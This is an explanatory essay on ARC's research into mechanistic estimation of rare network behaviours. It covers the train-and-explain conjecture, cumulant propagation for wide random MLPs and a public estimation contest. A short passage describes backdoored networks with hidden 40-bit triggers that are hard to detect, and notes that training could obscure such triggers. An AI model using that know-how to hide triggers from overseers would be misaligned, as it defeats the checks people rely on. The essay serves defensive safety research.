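Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, not random local search. Christiano addressed the difference in one sentence, conceding that gradient descent is "more complicated to analyze" but calling it very plausible that an argument that works for local search will also work for gradient descent. He gave no argument for this step, which matters a lot because gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, using a few times the compute needed to run the network. Training therefore takes far less compute than random trials would, and the search for an explanation has to succeed with that smaller amount.

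The search for an explanation could keep up with the model's training if it also used gradient descent, but then an explanation's score would have to improve gradually as the explanation got closer to being right. This doesn't happen with gliders. If one of a glider's five cells is missing, the other four don't travel, so an explanation based on those four predicts no more A-B patterns than an explanation with no glider. Christiano acknowledged that gradient descent could not be expected to find gliders in parallel with learning the model, and in his account a separate search has to find them.

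A small change to a model can also require a large change to its explanation. HighLife, a well-known variant of the game, adds the rule that a dead cell with six live neighbors also comes alive. That one change lets a small pattern copy itself, and an explanation of what happens on the grid now has to describe that pattern. The pattern sometimes arises from a random start, so watching the game would reveal it. In a neural network, a slight adjustment to the weights might connect two parts that didn't affect each other before, and the explanation would then have to account for everything they do together.

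### Structure that doesn't arise by chance

The repair also depends on a search being able to find important patterns by looking at random examples. This works in the thought experiment because the model fills its grid at random. A trained network's weights aren't random, because gradient descent set them. A structure that it built into them may affect every output, even though nobody would find it by drawing random weights.

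People have found patterns like this in the Game of Life by design. LifeWiki's *Sir Robin* describes a pattern of 282 live cells in a 31-by-79 box. Every six steps it moves two cells in one direction and one cell sideways, like a knight in chess. Recording which cells in the box are alive takes 2,449 bits. The probability that the pattern appears at a given place in a random grid at 10 percent density is about $10^{-380}$. Adam Goucher still found it in March 2018, by extending a partial pattern that Tomas Rokicki had found.

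Goucher's account of the search, *A rather satisfying winter* on the blog cp4space, explains what made this possible. The program built the pattern row by row. Given six rows, it used a logic solver to find every possible next row that left room for several more. It had extended the front of the pattern about 287,000 times when it began to overtake Rokicki's partial result. Each extension took much more work than a single random trial, but 287,000 is tiny compared with $10^{380}$.

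This supports Christiano's claim about steps, since a search that builds on partial results can find something that chance never would. But the search needed a good way to recognize promising partial results, and looking almost right was not enough. In 2004 Eugene Langvagen found a pattern that almost moved like a knight, with only two cells wrong after six steps. The error spread and destroyed the pattern, and nobody found a perfect one for 14 years. Instead, Goucher's program looked for rows that obeyed the rules exactly, even when the pattern was far from complete.

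An explanation search would need a similar test for incomplete explanations, one that works for whatever structure training builds. Christiano's argument covers structures that appear often by chance, because running the model reveals them. It also covers structures that training adds in small steps, if the explanation can grow in equally small steps. The difficult case is a structure that training builds gradually but whose explanation is useless until it is complete. The glider example doesn't rule this out, and cryptography and number theory offer some possible examples.

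### Plausible, but not shown

Christiano presented the limit on search cost as the key conjecture and did not claim to have proven it. He wrote in the same post that his discussion "elides many complexities" and that "all I've really said is that the conjecture looks plausible to me so far".

Christiano described a more specific version of the plan in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He said that ARC hopes to learn a single explanation of the whole network over the course of training, still about as large as the network. A very specific question may need some extra advice, about as long as the question itself. The explanation can leave out the endless unimportant details of what the network does, because the estimator can work them out by using more compute. The estimator would then do some of the work that Christiano had assigned to a separate search in the glider example.

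Christiano's evidence that the search is computationally feasible is indirect. In *Returning to ARC*, he points to the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent finds, which he calls "a bold hypothesis about the scaling laws for finding vs explaining phenomena". But the phenomena mathematicians find are mostly simple enough for a person to notice, and gradient descent has no such limit. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and says that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

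## The "train and explain" conjecture

Christiano's argument about the compute needed to find an explanation was vague about how good the explanation has to be and how much more compute the search may use than training. ARC tried to make both precise in November 2025. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has a good enough explanation. According to its train-and-explain conjecture, an algorithm can also find one with an amount of compute comparable to training.

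### Matching the accuracy of random tests

Both statements compare an explanation with sampling. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and developers want its average output. If they estimate it by averaging over $N$ sampled inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC writes $N$ as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs, and 0.001 to a million.

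An estimator matches sampling if it meets three requirements at every tolerance:

1. Its running time is at most $O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, a constant multiple of the time that sampling takes.
2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves on average.
3. It is mechanistic.

ARC thinks this is possible because an estimate that is wrong by more than chance would produce must have missed some structure. Take the circuit ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), with random bits as inputs. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the halves as independent gives the whole circuit a 1/16 probability of being true. The correct probability is 1/8, because $x_2$ appears in both halves. With advice that records the shared input, the estimator can correct this error without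 running the circuit.

Other facts about a circuit have no explanation, and the estimator has to check them itself. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, only the first ten affect the output, and its outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those ten are as arbitrary as coin flips. Good advice records that the other 90 bits make no difference. The estimator then tries as many of the 1,024 combinations as it has time for and counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. For circuits of this kind, the typical errors in percentage points are:

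| Runs | Sampling | Estimator with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

At 512 runs, the estimator is only twice as accurate as sampling. ARC expects many networks to have a range of budgets like this, where even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling, so it asks only that an estimator match sampling. It hopes that an estimator that can do this on every network will do far better on trained ones, which have a lot of structure.

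ARC's safety plan depends on the hope that the estimators will do much better than the conjecture requires, because matching sampling is a weak guarantee for rare events. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is $p = 10^{-9}$. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of $p^2 = 10^{-18}$. Sampling with a million runs has an expected squared error of about $p/10^6 = 10^{-15}$, a thousand times larger. Returning zero therefore meets the accuracy requirement until the budget reaches about a billion runs, which is enough for sampling to start finding catastrophes.

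### Keeping the answer out of the advice

ARC's first attempt at the principle had a loophole. The advice π could be the network's average output, and the estimator would only have to copy it.

To close it, ARC gives the network two inputs, $x$ and a context $c$. The estimator averages over $x$, and $c$ determines which average it has to estimate. In the camera example, $c$ might be a plan and $x$ the chance details, such as the weather and who walks past. ARC treats both as strings of random bits, which a generative model could turn into realistic scenes. The advice has to be ready before anyone draws $c$.

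The matching sampling principle then runs as follows. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every setting of the parameters θ there is advice π of length $|\pi| \le O(|\theta|)$, such that the estimator meets the three requirements at every tolerance. The accuracy requirement is now an average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

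When contexts are long, the limit on length stops the advice from listing an answer for every context. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ contexts, far too many to cover in a string the size of a network. If $c$ has 37 bits, there are only about 137 billion, and a complete list of answers would fit in a string the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The principle also covers architectures with short contexts, where only the requirement to be mechanistic could rule out such a list.

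ARC has two other reasons for keeping π short. It wants to adjust π by gradient descent alongside θ, and a much longer string would make each step slower. It also thinks that an object with far more independent structure than its size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

The accuracy requirement is an average because no estimator could do well on every context. For example, an architecture could treat $c$ as a computer program and run it on $x$. Advice written before anyone chose the program can't explain that specific program. As a result, the principle guarantees little about any single question, including the one that matters to developers who fear a particular catastrophe.

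The split between θ and $c$ also separates what a network has learned from what is random. For a network with random weights, ARC can put the weights in $c$ and leave θ empty, so there is nothing for advice to explain. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats random logic formulas and several other problems the same way.

### Two algorithms and one seed

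The matching sampling principle does not specify how to find π. The train-and-explain conjecture adds a training algorithm $T$ and an explaining algorithm $E$, which both receive the same seed $s$, a string of random bits. $T$ outputs the parameters, $\theta = T(s)$, and $E$ outputs the advice, $\pi = E(s)$.

According to the conjecture, for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every training algorithm $T$ there is an explaining algorithm $E$ with

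$$\text{Time}(E) \le O(\text{Time}(T)),$$

such that the estimator meets the same three requirements at every tolerance. The accuracy requirement keeps the form it had in the matching sampling principle, with $T(s)$ in place of θ and $E(s)$ in place of π, but the outer average on each side now runs over seeds as well as contexts.

The seed fixes every random choice in training, including the starting weights and the examples used at each step. With the same seed, $E$ can replay the whole run and inspect the network at any point. The replay takes exactly $\text{Time}(T)$, so it fits within the limit. In practice the two algorithms would run side by side. If $E$ received only the finished parameters, its task would be post-hoc interpretability.

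Because the estimator comes before the training algorithm $T$ in the conjecture, one estimator has to serve every way of training a given architecture. The explaining algorithm $E$ comes after $T$ and can be designed for it, so a company that changed its training method might need a new $E$. The conjecture bounds only the error averaged over seeds, so $E$ can fail on some training runs. A company that trains its largest model only once therefore can't be sure that $E$ will work on that run.

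The alternative to designing $E$ is to hope that its counterpart for the finished network exists. If $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited computation, the conjecture turns back into the matching sampling principle, because $T$ can search for the parameters that are hardest to explain and $E$ can search for the best advice about them.

### Short explanations that nobody can find

Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* uses backdoors to show why an estimator might need advice. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a network's behavior when a secret trigger appears in the input. Suppose the trigger is 40 bits long and the network outputs 1 only when the first 40 bits of the input match it. The average output is then $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The explanation is short because it only has to give the 40 bits and identify the part of the network that checks them. But someone with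 only the finished network may have no efficient way to tell that it has a backdoor.

$E$ is in a better position because, if the backdoor arose during training, $E$ can replay every step $T$ took to create it. This gives $E$ the information it needs, but $E$ still has to recognize what those steps built, and $T$ might obscure the trigger along the way. So the matching sampling principle could be true for a network that no $E$ can explain with a feasible amount of compute.

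One reader of *Returning to ARC* dismissed the plan as a bet that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Christiano replied that the two aren't really related. The form of the conjecture supports him, because $E$ only has to explain a network whose construction it can replay, not an arbitrary one, and the estimator doesn't have to be able to check the explanation.

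### Unlucky parameters

The estimator has to accept its advice unchecked. ARC defends this requirement with a case in which the parameters are "unlucky", meaning that a network's average output is, purely by chance, far from what one would expect from its structure.

Suppose $T$ generates a million candidate networks, each with arbitrary outputs of 0 or 1 on the same 1,024 inputs, and keeps the network that outputs 1 most often. A typical candidate outputs 1 on about 512 inputs, give or take 16. The best of a million outputs 1 on about 590, so its average output is 0.576 rather than 0.5. The excess comes entirely from how $T$ selected the network, and nothing in the network accounts for it.

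If the estimator has time for 100 runs, sampling would typically be off by 5 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator that checks 100 inputs and assumes the rest split evenly would be off by nearly 7 points, so it would fail the accuracy requirement. But $E$ can detect that $T$ kept the best of a million candidates and record in π that the average is 7.6 points higher than the structure implies. The estimator must use this figure without verifying it, because that would require checking far more inputs than it has time for.

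In this small example the estimator could check everything with about ten times as many runs, but no fixed multiple is enough in general. If θ has $|\theta|$ bits, $T$ can choose among $2^{|\theta|}$ settings, and the largest squared deviation it can find by chance grows in proportion to $|\theta|$. An estimator that didn't trust its advice would need a budget of

$$O\left(\frac{|\theta|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right).$$

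For a network the size of GPT-3, the extra factor is more than a hundred billion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

ARC also argues that a solution to the train-and-explain conjecture would guarantee that $E$ produces good advice on average over seeds, so nobody would need to verify each advice string π separately. However, this guarantee covers only advice that $E$ actually produced. If a programming error or an attacker changed π, the estimator might be unable to detect the change, so developers would have to protect the explaining process as carefully as the model.

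### What "comparable to training" allows

The bound on $E$ permits any constant multiple of the training cost. An illustration with GPT-3 shows how much difference the constant makes. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, and GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. That comes to

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

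floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The conjecture would allow any of the following costs for $E$:

| Cost of $E$ relative to training | FLOPs for $E$ | Alignment tax | Total relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% | 2 times |
| Tenfold | $3.15 \times 10^{24}$ | 1,000% | 11 times |
| Hundredfold | $3.15 \times 10^{25}$ | 10,000% | 101 times |

If producing an explanation made training a hundred times more expensive, a company with a fixed budget could spend only about 1 percent of it on training the model. Its model would be much weaker than that of a rival with the same budget that skipped the explanation.

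The conjecture does rule out a ratio of $E$'s compute to training compute that keeps growing with the amount of training. If $E$'s compute grew with the square of training compute and equaled it for GPT-3, then for a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, $E$ would need a hundred times that model's training compute.

The estimator's own running time adds to this. GPT-3 needs about $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations to read 1,000 tokens. At a tolerance of 0.001, the estimator may use as much compute as a million such runs. That is $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or about a tenth of a percent of the compute used in training. A billion runs would take slightly more compute than training. In ARC's notation, $M_\theta$ also includes the catastrophe detector, which could take much longer to run than the model, and developers would need many estimates if they trained the model against them.

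### From chosen behaviors to the whole model

The conjecture also changed what ARC wants to explain. In 2022 ARC hoped to define the goal of interpretability precisely enough to automate the work with gradient descent and search. People would choose a behavior, such as a catastrophe detector never firing, and a loss function would score how well a candidate explanation accounted for it. A search with a limited budget would then look for the best-scoring explanation.

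That plan ran into the problem of capacity allocation, which is deciding which facts to explain when the explanation has limited capacity. The loss function would have had to direct the search toward parts of the model that could hide deception and away from trivia. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended a set of critical posts by David Matolcsi to readers who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi thought that explaining anything interesting would require solving capacity allocation, and that nobody had a solution.

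By 2026 Christiano believed that ARC could do without it, at least in explaining the model's own computation. He now describes a family of estimators,

$$\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi),$$

where $X$ is the quantity to estimate and $m$ is the compute budget. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained one, it is the single explanation of the whole network that Christiano hopes to learn during training, and it serves for every question.

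The budget $m$ partly replaces capacity allocation. In the circuit with 100 input bits, π should include the fact that 90 of them do not affect the output, but not the 1,024 arbitrary outputs, which the estimator works through as $m$ grows. So π should contain all the structure the model has learned, and the unstructured details do not need to be ranked by importance.

A single explanation also suits the way companies train models. A language model spends much of its training predicting text, before it is given the job that the safety questions are about. It was unclear under the old plan which behavior $E$ should explain at that stage. In the new plan, $E$ records structure as it forms, and the safety questions come later.

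The extra advice that Christiano allows for very specific questions could be long. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he says that predicting which of two chess programs will win requires understanding both. By the same reasoning, if the catastrophe detector consists of large language models, estimating how often it fires requires an explanation of both those models and the one under test.

Christiano concedes that the new plan looks more ambitious, since it requires explaining everything the model has learned. He thinks this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage and makes the rest of the agenda more plausible. It also means that if ARC fails to explain a purely computational task, it can no longer attribute the failure to facts that needed no explanation.

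### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

Running time and squared error have exact definitions, but "mechanistic" still doesn't. Hilton said in his 2025 talk that ARC's researchers can judge most cases with some confidence and that few borderline ones remain, but that they cannot yet state the definition in a form that others could check.

The distinction between sampling and mechanistic estimation can be fine. Winer considers estimating how many numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If we add up the scores of $m$ randomly chosen numbers, dividing the sum by $m$ is sampling, while dividing it by $2^{30}$ gives a mechanistic estimate, because it counts the unchecked numbers as zero on average. A mechanistic estimate can therefore use random choice, as long as it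 only determines what to examine.

The gap in the definition matters more once $E$ is involved, because $E$ has a whole training run's worth of compute. It could test the network on many contexts, train a second network to predict the average output from $c$, and output that second network as π. The estimator would then only have to run it. This might be very accurate for random contexts, but it would assume that untested contexts resemble tested ones. Winer's rule forbids that assumption for any object, however it was derived. The requirements on time and error don't forbid it, so only the undefined word rules this approach out.

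ARC spent about six months in 2026 on a possible way around this. If a sampler's squared error after $m$ runs is proportional to $1/m$, then adding up its errors at every budget gives

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots,$$

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this total stays finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. If that were true, AI systems might find mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones with a finite total, without anyone defining "mechanistic". ARC did find such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of possible inputs that satisfy a random logic formula.

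Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, a note of 4 December. ARC verified it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts only how many times an estimator looks up entries in a random table. The general version, which counts all computation, is very likely false too, though proving this may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

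Hilton and colleagues write that the counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which doesn't require a speedup, and they consider it only weak evidence against the principle. It does more to weaken their hope for a simple formal substitute. Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often achieve the same speedup without being mechanistic.

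The form of the advice π is also open, since the conjecture treats it only as a string of bits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested that π should be a program shorter than θ that quickly rebuilds it, on the theory that any structure capable of misleading an estimator also makes the parameters easier to compress. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on incompressible networks without advice, then apply it to the compressed version of a structured network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) raises a doubt about this approach. A network might first put its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights would miss it.

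### What would refute the conjecture

The matching sampling principle covers every architecture, so a single counterexample would refute it, and the counterexample need not be a neural network. One permitted architecture is a general-purpose computer that reads θ as a program and runs it for up to a million steps. ARC shows that an estimator for this case would give an estimator for every other architecture. A counterexample could be a program whose average output no mechanistic estimator can match, whatever advice of the permitted length it receives.

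The train-and-explain conjecture can be false even if the principle is true. A single training algorithm would refute it if the resulting networks had good explanations that took far more computation to find than training did. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a problem has no fast solution, so a counterexample would probably depend on an unproven assumption, such as that nobody can break a certain code.

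Either refutation could lead to a dispute over the word "mechanistic". ARC might reply that the critic had excluded a legitimate estimator, or that a contrived training algorithm has little to do with gradient descent. The second reply would mean giving up the claim about every $T$, but the safety plan could still work with a narrower conjecture about the algorithms that companies use. A proof of the full conjecture with a constant of a million would not help those companies. The plan would fail if, for ordinary networks trained in the ordinary way, the compute needed for the best $E$ kept growing faster than the compute needed for training.

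## Wide networks: from random weights to a trained layer

Every network starts training with random weights, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has begun by building estimators for random networks. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the first case of a claim, then proves that each case leads to the next. The base case is a network at initialization. The inductive step would take an explanation that works after some number of gradient steps and update it to work after one more. ARC has an estimator that beats sampling in the base case if the network is wide and not too deep. For the inductive step, it has partial results on one simple kind of trained network and a general idea that it doesn't think works as stated.

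### Cumulant propagation in a tiny network

The base case uses multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with $n$ neurons in each layer, where $n$ is called the width and every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The goal is to estimate the average of each output.

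ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of all the inputs together and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided each neuron's values are and how groups of three neurons depend on each other, and higher orders continue the pattern. In a bell curve, all cumulants from the third order up are zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

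The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the inputs. Their means are 0, their variances are 1, and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If a layer's inputs have means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, then multiplying by the weights $W$ gives means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact, and higher orders follow the same pattern.
3. Apply ReLU. This step is approximate. It treats each neuron's value as close to a bell curve and works out the cumulants after ReLU. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the new mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399σ.
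4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then output the means of the last one.

A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its hidden neurons are $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Each hidden neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0, variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If $a - b$ followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.399 × 0.826 ≈ 0.329.

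The exact answer is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) \approx 0.282$, so the estimate is 17 percent too high. The error arises because $a - b$ isn't bell-shaped. For example, it is exactly 0 when both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. The third cumulant of $a - b$ is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. Wide networks are easier to estimate than this one because each neuron adds up hundreds of inputs, and such sums usually come close to a bell curve.

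Covariances matter when neurons share an input. Suppose the second neuron is $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ instead. Then $a$ and $b$ are never both positive, and their covariance is −0.159. The variance of $a - b$ rises to 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, which gives an estimate of 0.399. This estimate is exact because $a - b = x_1$. An estimator that ignored the covariance would still return 0.329.

### Beating sampling at width 256

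ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but the early version wasn't accurate enough to compete with sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) identifies the cause and corrects it. In a random network of large width $n$, the covariance of two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so dropping its higher powers causes little error. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the same approximation causes an error there that persists however wide the network is. The new version calculates the variances and similar terms separately. When the team removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

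With the corrections, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $K$ is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. Each extra order divides the squared error by about $n$ and multiplies the work by about $n$. Sampling has the same tradeoff, since dividing its squared error by $n$ takes $n$ times as many runs. The method is more efficient than sampling because it stores the large tables of third-order and higher cumulants in a compact form, which reduces the work by another factor of $n$.

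Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough tolerance ε, this version needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for it is experimental.

The experiments used networks up to 256 neurons wide and compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

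Depth is a problem because each layer's approximation errors pass into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for a method of order $K$ on a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. Their measurements roughly fit this. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would then multiply this bound by $8^3 = 512$ for a third-order method. The relative error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

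The method also does less well when measured by running time. It beats sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says it often loses on deeper ones. Most of the running time goes to a small fraction of the arithmetic, which the team wrote in unoptimized Python. Better engineering could probably fix that, but slowing the growth of the error with depth would take a better algorithm.

### Rare events in a random network

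For safety, it matters more whether the method can estimate small probabilities. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeds 3, so that the average output is the probability of a rare event. They compared a third-order version of their method with 5,695 sampling runs, which used about as much compute.

Once an event is rarer than about one in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It outperformed every other method tested for events as rare as roughly one in 50 million. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

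The advantage over sampling therefore grows as events get rarer, which is what ARC needs, but at this budget it disappears well before probabilities reach one in a billion. These rare events are also an easy kind, because a random neuron's value is the sum of many small contributions, and the event happens when they add up to something unusually large. A trained network might instead fail because of a specific mechanism it learned, and this experiment can't show whether the method would find one.

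### Training on the estimate

ARC would like to use these estimates to train networks as well as to test them. Ordinary training lowers the loss on sampled examples, so if a dangerous event never appears in the sample, training does nothing to prevent it. Cumulant propagation estimates the average loss with a formula, and gradient descent can lower that estimate directly. ARC calls this mechanistic training. If the estimate included the chance of the dangerous event, training could make the event less likely without producing an example of it.

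The paper tests the idea with mechanistic distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a random "teacher". The teacher had a width of 16 and the student a width of 8. Cumulant propagation treats the two as a single network with a shared input and calculates the means and covariances of their outputs. For one pair of outputs $A$ and $B$, the loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

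The student did learn from this loss, but slightly less efficiently than one trained by ordinary gradient descent with about the same compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their accuracy guarantees cover only random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. Second, the sampling errors in gradient descent vary from step to step and partly cancel, while a slightly wrong formula can push the student in the same wrong direction every time.

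Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks on such estimates in 2022, by propagating means and covariances, for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC opened the problem to the public in May 2026 in a contest run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed compute budget. They could use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC conceded that its own methods "break down as the depth grows", but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

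In the first prize round, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The round ran until the end of July and used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, which the participant jamesrahenry posted in August, gives more detail on the published entries. One team found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method also became unstable. Errors in the estimated means neither grew nor faded as they passed from layer to layer, so they added up across the network. Two teams independently built the same improved sampling method, which replaces random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly around a sphere.

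Some entrants combined the two approaches. One ran random inputs through the network and used an analytic estimate of the sixth layer's averages to correct for unrepresentative draws, which cut the variance of its results by a factor of 2.4. The census can't show what worked best, because the top entrants on the leaderboard had published nothing.

For the second round, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation. The conjectured error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 in the first round and 1/64 in the second. The four-layer networks in ARC's paper also had a ratio of 1/64.

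The change had a large effect. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a third-order cumulant method that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. By 504aldo's own measurements, it scored more than 200 times better than sampling. For networks of this size, the algorithm in ARC's paper would have needed 3.7 times the allowed compute, but 504aldo's version used a quarter of the allowance. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

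Part of the accuracy came from a shortcut that isn't strictly mechanistic. Tracking the fourth-order cumulants in full would have taken too much computation. 504aldo noticed that their relevant part was close to a multiple of the covariances, measured the multiplier for each layer on eight sample networks, and used these numbers on new ones. This halved the error, but nobody has derived the pattern from the structure of the networks. The shortcut seems to break Winer's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

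The second round closed on 17 October. A public score like 504aldo's doesn't determine a team's final place, because AIcrowd bases the prizes on a final run on unseen networks. The results of the two rounds suggest that cumulant propagation beats sampling when a network is wide enough for its depth, and that depth is still a weakness despite many people's work on it.

### Random networks need no learned explanation

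None of this tests whether an explanation can be learned, because a random network needs no advice. ARC points out that if the "training algorithm" only draws random weights, the explaining algorithm has no time to calculate anything interesting.

The base case is still useful, because a trained network usually keeps much of the disorder it started with. An estimator that couldn't handle random weights would probably fail on a mixture of random weights and learned structure. ARC also can't handle some random networks yet. Recurrent networks, such as those in AlgZoo, use the same weights at every step. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

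### One trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, in 2025, was an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights keep their random starting values, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. Before a final activation function, the network calculates

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ has $n_0$ inputs, $n_1$ is the number of hidden neurons, $w_i$ is the list of first-layer weights for neuron $i$, φ is an activation function such as ReLU, and the $v_i$ are the trained weights.

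ARC splits the task into two problems. The first is to find an estimator that, given suitable advice, matches sampling for every choice of $v$. The second is to find a fast algorithm that computes this advice from the full record of training. Solving both would prove the train-and-explain conjecture for this kind of network.

Cumulant propagation can fail here because it drops high-order cumulants, which is safe only if they are small. The third cumulant of $f$, for instance, is a sum over all triples of hidden neurons:

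$$\kappa_3(f) = \sum_{i,j,k} v_i v_j v_k\,\kappa(h_i,h_j,h_k), \qquad h_i = \phi(w_i \cdot x).$$

With 1,000 hidden neurons, this sum has a billion terms. If the weights $v$ have random signs, most terms cancel, and the total is typically tens of thousands of times the size of one term. If training set the signs so that the terms reinforced each other, the total could be thousands of times larger. The same can happen at the tenth or twentieth order, so no fixed cutoff is safe for every $v$.

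### Hermite tables as advice

ARC solves this by writing $f$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, from which an estimator can calculate the cumulants of $f$. The first four Hermite polynomials are $1$, $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. When inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, any two different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, so each one captures a separate part of $f$.

With many inputs, the advice is a set of tables (tensors), one for each degree $d$. The table $S_d$ has $d$ dimensions and holds the coefficients of degree $d$. $S_0$ is a single number, the average of $f$. $S_1$ is a list with one entry for each input, and $S_2$ is a square grid with one entry for each pair of inputs.

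They have a simple formula if every $w_i$ has length 1. In that case $w_i \cdot x$ follows a standard bell curve, and the activation function has the expansion

$$\phi(z) = \sum_{d=0}^{\infty} \frac{c_d}{d!}\,\mathrm{He}_d(z), \qquad c_d = \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\,\mathrm{He}_d(z)],$$

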